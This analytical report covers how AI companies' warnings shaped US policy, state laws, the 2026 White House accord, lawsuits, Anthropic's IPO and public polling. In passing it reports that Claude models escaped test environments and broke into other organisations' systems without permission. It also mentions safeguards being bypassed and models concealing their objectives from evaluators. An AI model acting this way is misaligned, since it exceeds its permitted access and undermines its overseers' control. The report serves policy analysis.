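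It fits the postponed order less well. In May 2026 Bessent and other officials wanted the order because they took the security risks of frontier models seriously, and the National Security Agency was to lead the testing. The objection about China came from a venture capitalist outside the government. The race story helped weaken a measure that the government's own security officials had helped design.

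## What warnings have done to law and policy

The executive order that Trump postponed in May 2026 grew out of Anthropic's warning about what Mythos Preview could do to computer systems. By then company leaders had been warning governments for three years, and at first they had asked for much more than a voluntary review.

### One sentence, a summit and an order

On 16 May 2023 Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a system of licences for the most capable AI models. Two weeks later he, Amodei, Hassabis and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. They agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". The statement named no policy, so people who disagreed about policy could easily sign it, but governments could also agree with it and do nothing.

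The specific request for licences failed. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Democrat and Republican, proposed an independent licensing body that September, but Congress never created one. When California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill with binding rules, in 2024, OpenAI opposed it and argued that the federal government should handle the risks it addressed. Anthropic asked legislators to amend the bill so that the state could not enforce it until harm had occurred. Legislators largely agreed, and Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

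Warnings had more effect in Britain. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on 24 May 2023 and announced a global summit on AI safety two weeks later. At Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration imposed no obligations. A more lasting result was the British institute that tested Mythos Preview in 2026. It grew out of a taskforce that the government had funded in April 2023, before Sunak met the three men, so they deserve only part of the credit.

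President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 two days before the summit. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations and hand over their safety test results. The companies were one source of his worry about AI. Bruce Reed, then his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that another was a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. The order gave officials information but no power to stop a release, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

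### What senators took from the hearings

Altman's testimony opened a series of six hearings on AI that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all six, a total of 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented and grouped passages from the hearings by theme, to find beliefs about AI that company witnesses expressed and senators took up.

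Leach found three beliefs: AI will bring tremendous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies that build it are promoting American values. None of the three is that AI will cause a catastrophe, although several witnesses warned of one. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. But Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. A senator who thinks AI is unstoppable can take a warning seriously and still not try to slow AI down.

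The best example of a senator picking up a belief from an AI company is about curing cancer. In May 2023, Altman said that OpenAI was building tools that might one day help cure cancer, but that its current systems could not. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without mentioning that caveat.

The examples about China are less convincing. Leach writes that senators began linking AI to American values after industry witnesses had done so. But Senator Chris Coons spoke about AI that reinforces the values of the Chinese Communist Party at the first hearing, and the company witnesses whom Leach quotes on foreign competition testified at later ones. Coons did not get the idea from their testimony, though he may have heard it from companies elsewhere.

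Leach gives examples without counts, so readers cannot tell how often senators voiced a belief. Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but the study's industry category includes Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Leach also says that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider limiting the companies' power, which is hard to reconcile with his proposal to license them. The study is good evidence of what people in the room took for granted, but Leach did not test whether those beliefs changed any bill.

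### The state laws that passed

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics for advice. Their "California Report on Frontier AI Policy" (2025) recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices. It cited the developers' own recent findings that their models were getting closer to helping novices make biological weapons. This is some of the clearest evidence that company warnings influenced a law. The warnings were test results, which are easier to check than speeches about extinction.

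California Governor Newsom signed SB 53, an AI safety bill, in September 2025. Anthropic had endorsed the bill, while Meta and OpenAI lobbied against it, according to TechCrunch's "California Governor Newsom signs landmark AI safety bill SB 53" (2025). OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by following federal or European arrangements. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before passing the bill.

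New York's legislature passed a much stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. After heavy industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. By then, the super PAC Leading the Future had announced a campaign against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress.

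Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires the independent audits that California had taken out. It was the first state law to require such audits annually, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
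| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers |
| Safety plans | Publish them | Publish them | Publish them |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report them |
| Outside audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei counts all three among the laws Anthropic helped pass. That claim is fair for SB 53, on which Anthropic broke with its largest rivals, but in New York the company was happier with the weaker version of the law.

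None of the three laws lets a state block a model's release on the grounds that it is dangerous. They mostly require the safety frameworks that companies were already publishing. This still has some value because a company cannot exempt itself from a law, whereas Anthropic could drop its promise to pause in a single day.

### June 2026: a request for the power to block, and a block

WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* cites two officials who said senior aides changed Trump's mind about the postponed order by persuading him that the administration could not put off a framework for AI indefinitely. The aides could point to a model that the government's own experts could examine, whereas the extinction statement of 2023 gave experts nothing to examine.

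Amodei published his essay the same month. Until then he had supported only disclosure rules. Anthropic's own safety policy had made him wary of writing detailed rules too early, he explains, because requirements that hardly mattered could end up taking 95% of the compliance work. Mythos Preview convinced him that the dangers were now clear enough for binding rules. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration can keep on the ground, and proposes a similar system:

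1. A qualified outside body tests every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
2. If the tests reveal an unacceptable risk, the government can block the release or reverse it.
3. The government can use this power only against those four dangers, and the law protects companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

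Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay and promised substantial money to support it. In 2024 the company had asked California not to act before harm occurred, but it now wanted the federal government to have the power to do so. Amodei says the evidence had changed. That is a reasonable explanation, but it also means Anthropic resisted this kind of power when a legislature was close to granting it and asked for it when Congress was deadlocked.

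That June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them, both inside the United States and abroad. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government relaxed the controls about two weeks later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

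Anthropic's warning in April probably made this order more likely. The company had said that models of this class were dangerous without strong safeguards, so a hole in the safeguards looked like an emergency. But the administration had also been in open conflict with Anthropic since February, and a hostile official could have used the same hole as a pretext. Amodei's proposal includes outside testers and protection against favouritism to guard against this, but the export controls the government used had neither.

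### September 2026: warnings or incidents?

On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' "Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'..." (2026). By the end of the month he had agreed to an AI hotline with China and signed a safety accord with six companies.

The hotline came out of Xi Jinping's state visit, when the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official versions, which match almost word for word except that the White House writes "super intelligence" and China's State Council writes "AI". The White House announced that the two sides had agreed to use the new term, but the notice from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency,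 *Urgent* (2026), also uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, a bigger gap than the difference in wording. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought such small steps could keep problems from escalating.

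On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes it at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and measures to keep them from hacking into other systems;
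- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works;
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The outside auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls that work as designed could pass. The accord leaves out the most difficult parts of what Amodei had proposed 17 days earlier.

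| Amodei's proposal, 12 September | The accord, 29 September |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with continuing access like an employee's | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no set level of access |
| Common safety standards | Regular meetings at which the companies develop standards |
| Limits on the rate of progress | None |
| Government support for some of these steps | A remark that laws or regulations may make sense "over time" |

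Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, who had both opposed a coordinated slowdown that month, could sign it without changing their position.

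The accord's wording suggests that the summer's incidents influenced it more than warnings of extinction did. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the promise about hacking to disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar failures. The accord's four layers address such failures and contain nothing about extinction or AI that builds its own successors. The agreement with China is also about incidents. Trump could therefore accept both and still think the larger fear was a hoax.

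But the warnings did contribute. Amodei and Altman had each promised to let in outside evaluators before the White House asked every signatory for something similar. In 2023, before there were any such incidents, companies had promised Biden that outsiders would test their models. Warnings alone could therefore lead to voluntary promises from companies when the president was already concerned, but a president who was not concerned seems to have needed incidents as well. Warnings and incidents are also hard to separate completely, because the public learned of many of the incidents from the companies themselves, and Amodei built his case for a slowdown on one of them.

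On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In official American usage, a word for systems far beyond human ability now also covers ordinary software such as spam filters, so a legislator who wants to restrict superintelligence will first have to specify which systems they mean.

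On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence ("Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...", Washington Examiner, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China ("Trump says AI risks can be managed...", Reuters, 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" ("Trump warns against robust regulations...", Bloomberg, 2026). His language about risk had softened since the "hoax" remark, but the promises in the accord were still voluntary in early December.

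### Warnings as evidence against the people who gave them

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development" (2026).

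The warnings are useful to the nonprofits because courts, which usually exclude out-of-court statements, make an exception for a party's own words. If Amodei has written that AI might escape human control, Anthropic can hardly claim that it never considered the possibility. The warnings show that the companies knew of a risk, but not how large it is or that building AI despite it is unlawful. California law also requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property through the unfair practice, which is hard to show for a catastrophe that has not happened. Even if the nonprofits can show such a loss, a judge may hesitate to halt an industry that Congress and the state legislature have chosen not to stop.

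In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents", 2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models (Axios, "The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe", 2026).

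The FTC can act against practices that are deceptive or unfair. A company's public warnings help it in a deception case, because it is harder to mislead customers about a danger it has already described to them, but they may hurt it in an unfairness case. There the FTC would have to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and an executive's statement that nobody knows how to control these systems would support that claim. The agency would also have to show that the benefits do not outweigh the harm, and companies could cite their own essays about curing disease as evidence of the benefits.

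These cases could make companies less candid about risks. Suppose a safety researcher wants to publish a finding that a model sometimes deceives its testers. A lawyer who has read the Public Citizen complaint may advise against it, and the public would then know less about the danger. Companies also have a reason to disclose, because customers and investors can sue over a danger that a company knew about and hid. The state laws reduce the problem by requiring disclosure, since a company gains little by keeping quiet about an incident it must report within 72 hours.

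### Did the rules favour the largest companies?

If the companies gave their warnings to win protection from competitors, the resulting rules should burden small rivals more than large ones. But the revenue thresholds in the California and New York laws spare smaller companies the heaviest requirements, as Amodei pointed out about SB 53 in his reply to Sacks. SB 53 still puts some lighter duties on smaller companies that train frontier models.

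Few start-ups would reach that point anyway. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the same training threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 calculations. On Nvidia H100 chips that run at 40% of their capacity and rent for $2 an hour, a training run of that size would cost about $140 million. Newer chips lower the price, but not to what a typical new company could afford.

Amodei's June proposal is more open to the charge, because in his essay he bases the threshold on computing power and mentions no exemption for low revenue. Suppose outside testing costs $5 million a model. A small company would feel that more than a large one, but it would already have spent about $140 million on training, so testing would add less than 4% to the cost of the model. That disadvantage would hardly keep out a well-funded competitor.

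The companies did better at keeping the rules light for themselves. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just reaches the threshold, and 0.01% for one with $10 billion. New York's original bill was strict on large developers, and the industry got it rewritten. Companies won these lighter rules by arguing against strict ones, while the warnings of doom strengthened the case for strict rules. The June order against Fable 5 fits the charge of regulatory capture even less well, because it forced the company best known for its warnings to turn off its products.

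The accord gives the charge more support. It has no revenue threshold because it covers only the companies that signed, and those companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Start-ups, universities and developers of open models have no part in those meetings. If Congress later turns the standards into law, as the signatories suggest it might, competitors will have to follow rules that six of the industry's largest companies wrote.

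## What the stories do to investment

Investors can act on a story within minutes, and their trades affect prices. But prices also respond to sales, interest rates and rivals' products, so it is hard to tell how much of a price change came from what a company said.

### How a story moves money

A story can change the profits that investors expect. Suppose that Halden, the invented AI company that described one launch in three ways, has an ordinary software business worth $50 billion, but would be worth $5 trillion if its AI took over much of the world's office work. An investor who sees a 1% chance of that should value the company at about $100 billion, which is 99% of $50 billion plus 1% of $5 trillion. If a speech raises the investor's estimate to 3%, the value rises to about $199 billion. The value has nearly doubled even though Halden has no new customers and nobody has data good enough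 to tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance.

Fear of missing out can lead people to invest even if they doubt the story. A fund manager who avoids Halden may lose clients if the shares double, but one who buys the shares will have lost money along with most other managers if they collapse. Company leaders reason similarly. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that under-investing in AI was a much greater risk than over-investing.

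The race story can also persuade lenders that the government will support AI companies. Suppose a lender sees a 10% chance that Halden will default and repay nothing. If the lender believes that the government would cover half of such defaults, the expected loss falls from 10% to 5% of the loan, and Halden can borrow at a lower interest rate. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government "backstop" could help finance data centres. She soon withdrew the suggestion, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout.

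### Do share prices respond to talk?

Companies that talk about AI have done better on the stock market than companies that do not. The data company FactSet found that 306 of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index mentioned AI on their earnings calls for the third quarter of 2025. Their shares had risen by about 14% on average that year, against about 6% for the others. The comparison does not show how much of this gap came from the talk, because companies that sell chips or cloud computing have good reason to mention AI and were also earning more from it.

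*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) estimated how much of the work at each listed American company generative AI could do, without relying on what executives said. It then compared the companies' share prices after the release of ChatGPT. Shares in companies where AI could do more of the work returned about 0.4% more per day than shares in companies where it could do less. Investors were therefore reacting to a real product, though the study cannot show how much of the reaction was excitement.

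Hiring data give better evidence of real investment in AI. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (2024), Babina, Fedyk, He and colleagues used employees' CVs to measure how many AI specialists American companies hired between 2010 and 2018. When a company's share of these workers grew by one standard deviation more than average, its sales and market value grew by roughly a fifth more. Successful companies can also afford more specialists, which may explain part of the link.

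The clearest evidence that a label alone can raise a company's share price comes from the internet boom. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau's *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001) examines 95 companies that changed their names to internet-related ones in 1998 and 1999. Their shares gained about 74% more than expected over the ten days around the announcement, and the gain was similar whether or not the company did much business online. None of these AI studies isolates the effect of a label as well.

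### False claims about AI

Fraud cases also show that talk can attract money with little technology behind it. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $42 million. Saniger had told them that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors said the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines did the work by hand. Cases like this cannot show how often investors are fooled, because they include only founders the authorities caught.

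The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, has also brought civil cases. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over claims about their use of AI. The SEC could check whether Delphia's software used clients' data as advertised, but proving that a forecast of superintelligence by 2030 is false would be much harder.

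Forecasts can still expose a company to legal penalties. Sahoo (2026), in *Anthropic claims a potential $30T market*, cites Zymergen, a biotechnology company that the SEC penalised in 2024 over the market size it had presented to investors before going public. American law also protects forecasts less in an initial public offering (IPO) than in a listed company's later statements.

### DeepSeek and Nvidia

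On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, which cut its market value by about $590 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company in American history at the time. A week earlier the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at reasoning. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for the model underlying R1 cost about $5.6 million, a figure that left out earlier research and the purchase of chips. Investors worried that AI companies would need far fewer of Nvidia's chips than expected.

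DeepSeek's progress was real, and anyone could download R1 and test it. But DeepSeek had published the cost figure in December, a month before the shares fell, and the fall followed a weekend when its app and the story of cheap Chinese AI drew enormous attention. The timing suggests that the spread of the story contributed to the fall along with the facts, though one event cannot show how much.

Nvidia's shares regained about 9% the next day. DeepSeek had made an important advance, as investors believed, but any who expected it to reduce Nvidia's sales soon were wrong. Nvidia's revenue grew by more than half in its next financial year. Cheaper AI can also increase demand for chips, because people find more uses for it.

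### Aschenbrenner turns his essay into a fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund based on his forecast that AI companies would need vast amounts of computing power and electricity. He named it Situational Awareness, after his 2024 essay. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. It bought shares in chip, infrastructure and power companies, took stakes in a few start-ups, including Anthropic, and made smaller bets against industries that AI might leave behind. The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025, when the S&P 500 returned about 6%.

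Those gains support the part of the essay about demand for chips and power. They are not evidence that superintelligence will give one country lasting dominance, since a company that sells electricity to data centres can profit even if superintelligence never arrives. Six months is also too short to separate skill from luck. The fund gives Aschenbrenner a financial interest in persuading others, because its holdings rise in value if more investors accept his argument. But he made the argument before the fund earned these returns, and he stood to lose money if he was wrong.

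### Anthropic's prospectus and its chief executive's warnings

Investors considering Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 encountered both the boom and doom stories. In August the Wall Street Journal had reported that the company was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market was worth more than $30 trillion a year, close to the entire output of the American economy. *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the company based the figure on all the work AI models could do, not on existing software spending. The venture capitalist Alex Brunicki told Nolan that professional investors would treat such a number as a kind of mission statement and build their own forecasts, but small investors were more likely to take it at face value.

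Anthropic's prospectus describes the company's goal as a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Amodei's essay on AI's benefits. The company imagines millions of copies of Claude working independently for long periods (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). But it also warned of its revenue that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all" (IANS, 2026, *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*).

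Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anthropic's prospectus describes specific ways things could go wrong, although Mowshowitz thought it played down the danger. Nolan quotes its warnings that models could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", and that Anthropic may become less able to measure their alignment as they learn to conceal their objectives. Anthropic also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

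An amendment on 2 November added that Anthropic might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). In September Amodei had cited such acceleration as a reason to slow down, but an investor could read the amendment as a sign that Anthropic's products would soon improve quickly.

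Before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how lawyers would describe the risk of ending civilisation. The risk of extinction should make surprisingly little difference to the price of a share. If Halden's investor adds a 10% chance that everything becomes worthless, the company's value falls from $199 billion to $179 billion, a much smaller change than when the chance of success rose from 1% to 3%. Selling the shares to buy government bonds would not help, since extinction would make the bonds worthless too. A smaller disaster matters more to investors. If an accident led the government to ban Claude, Anthropic's shares would collapse while bonds kept their value.

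Buyers also accepted little control over how Anthropic handles these risks. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. A separate trust can choose most of the board.

### The share price from November to December

| Date in 2026 | Price per share |
|---|---|
| 10 November: expected range | $70 to $78 |
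| 19 November: offer price | $83 |
| 19 November: close | About $97 |
| Within a week of the offering | Below $83 |
| 4 December | About $120 |

Demand was strong enough for Anthropic to raise both the price and the size of the offering. It had planned to offer 825 million shares, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). It sold 980 million for about $81 billion, the largest IPO on record, the Associated Press reported in "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" (2026). Thomas Terrats described the fall below the offer price in Fortune's "Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?" (2026). The December figure comes from Fortune's "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating..." (2026), whose headline suggests one reason investors might have come to prefer Anthropic.

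The Associated Press valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading. At that closing price, the 13.1 billion shares that Bot Mutiny found in the filing would be worth about $1.27 trillion, or $1.55 trillion with employees' options and promised shares. Even the lowest figure is about 19 times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. In October 1999, a group of 199 internet stocks traded at about 21 times sales, based on totals that Nolan cites. Those companies were losing money as a group, whereas Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026.

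The return on an investment at a price this high depends heavily on how fast revenue grows. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* what a buyer would earn over ten years by investing in Anthropic at a valuation of $2 trillion. If revenue in the next year were $82 billion, and then grew as fast as that of Google's parent company did in its best decade, the buyer would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than from a government bond. If revenue in the next year were $193 billion instead, the buyer would earn 11.4% to 13.9% a year. Anthropic had published less than two years of quarterly results, and these were consistent with either forecast.

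### Did the September warnings affect demand?

The evidence does not establish whether Coxon's resignation and the calls for a slowdown helped or harmed demand for Anthropic's shares. That autumn, some investors were discussing a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion for the company, down from about $2 trillion. But Parekh reports this alongside news that quarterly revenue growth had slowed to 45%, after revenue more than doubled in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth to stronger competition from OpenAI and the poor reception of several Claude models.

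The successful offering fits Serazio's claim that danger sells, but the company's revenue had also grown fourteenfold in a year, which alone may explain why investors bought. The warnings did not scare away enough buyers to stop the offering, though they may have raised or lowered its price.

Customers' spending is no more conclusive. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, but only about three weeks of that quarter came after Coxon's announcement on 8 September. Monthly revenue for Anthropic and its competitors would be more useful, because most customers pay for what they use and can quickly cut back. Researchers would still have to allow for new models and price changes.

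### The Bank of England's warning

In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to global financial risks. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, according to Reuters' "Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges" (2026). The Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one part of the system more likely to spread. It also said share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

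Anthropic's finances show what "circular" can mean. Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in the company, sell it computing power and compete with it. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first six months of 2026 came through their cloud marketplaces. If Anthropic's sales fell, the same three companies could lose marketplace fees, a large customer for their data centres and part of the value of their investments.

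The best reply to the Bank is that customers are paying for AI in large and growing amounts. Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue in three months, which a story alone could not produce. Half of the Fortune 500 each pay it at least $100,000 a year. Parekh calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, but only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but that included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

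Revenue supports current spending better than it supports the commitments for later years. By November, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing. That total equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, examined $630 billion of these commitments and found that 70% of them by value were contracts the company could not cancel. Most of Anthropic's customers have made no such long-term commitment to it.

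## What the stories do to public attitudes

Most voters hear what AI companies say through the news, and few read a prospectus or an essay by a chief executive. What reaches them therefore depends partly on which stories journalists repeat.

### Which stories the press has carried

CSET has done two studies that counted frames in the press. The first covered three publications and looked only for talk of competition. It found that writers in Defense One, which mixes opinion with news, used such talk to urge change, or criticised it, more often than Reuters writers did. Outside the United States, the French and Russian governments most often used it to urge change.

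In the second, much larger study, CSET searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four frames: competition, killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. By 2020, competition appeared about as often as the other three combined. The killer robots frame was nearly as common as competition in 2015 but the least common of the four by 2020. The gold rush frame, which is closest to the boom narrative, peaked in 2018 and was the second most common in 2020.

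Newspapers for general readers converged on the competition frame, while specialist foreign policy publications came to frame AI in more varied ways. CSET suggests that the specialists' earlier talk may have encouraged everyone else to see AI as a contest. The timing is consistent with this, but both groups of journalists may also have been reacting to the same events. More than 95% of the articles used no identifiable frame, and many were plain financial reporting.

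Both counts end before ChatGPT's release, and neither measured the human extinction story separately. They show that the race story was well established in the press by 2020, but they don't show what readers were hearing in 2026.

### Where American opinion stood in autumn 2026

In a poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the pace is about right and 8% said it is too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, conducted the poll from 24 to 28 September, shortly after Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown.

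Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Slightly under half considered competition with China that important.

The wording of a survey question changes the answer, sometimes by a lot. Roser (2026) compares five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, published by Our World in Data. The table shows three of them. Its figure for Quinnipiac University is newer than Roser's, and its negative share for Gallup comes from Semafor's report.

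| Survey in 2026 | Choice offered | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | More concerned, more excited, or equally both | 52% | 9% |
| Gallup and Bentley University, May | More harm, more good, or equal amounts | Nearly 40% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, September | More harm or more good in daily life | 53% | 34% |

The share of optimists is nearly four times as large when a survey offers no middle answer. The share of pessimists varies much less and exceeds the share of optimists in all five surveys. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, one of the five, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, found that 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17% expected a positive one.

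Roser included only surveys that recruit people at random, because polls of volunteers can be very inaccurate. In one volunteer poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, 3% agreed.

The share of people who fear extinction also depends on how the question is worded. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser takes this to mean that 73% believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is a fair reading, but being "somewhat concerned" about what "could potentially" happen is much weaker than expecting it. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports a poll from earlier that month in which 63% saw a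 risk that AI could end humanity.

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing so by themselves. 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. The public is afraid of AI, but less often of AI agents causing harm by themselves, the danger that Amodei and Hubinger stress most.

### Caution or a lead over China

Americans like the idea of leading in AI. In *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, RAND asked people to rate the importance of American dominance from 0 to 10 and concluded that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a competitive race. Support was weaker in Pew's June survey, which used verbal answers instead of a numerical scale. In *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Pew Research Center reported that 43% called American leadership extremely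 or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. Among people aged 65 or over, 56% called it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

Questions like these do not measure what people would give up for the lead. When pollsters include a trade-off, most people choose caution. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to manage AI's risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The wording made caution easy to choose because it did not mention that a careful country might fall behind.

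In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if these might give China the lead, and a majority did. Even on those terms, more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. But *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) also reports that in the company's 2025 survey most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

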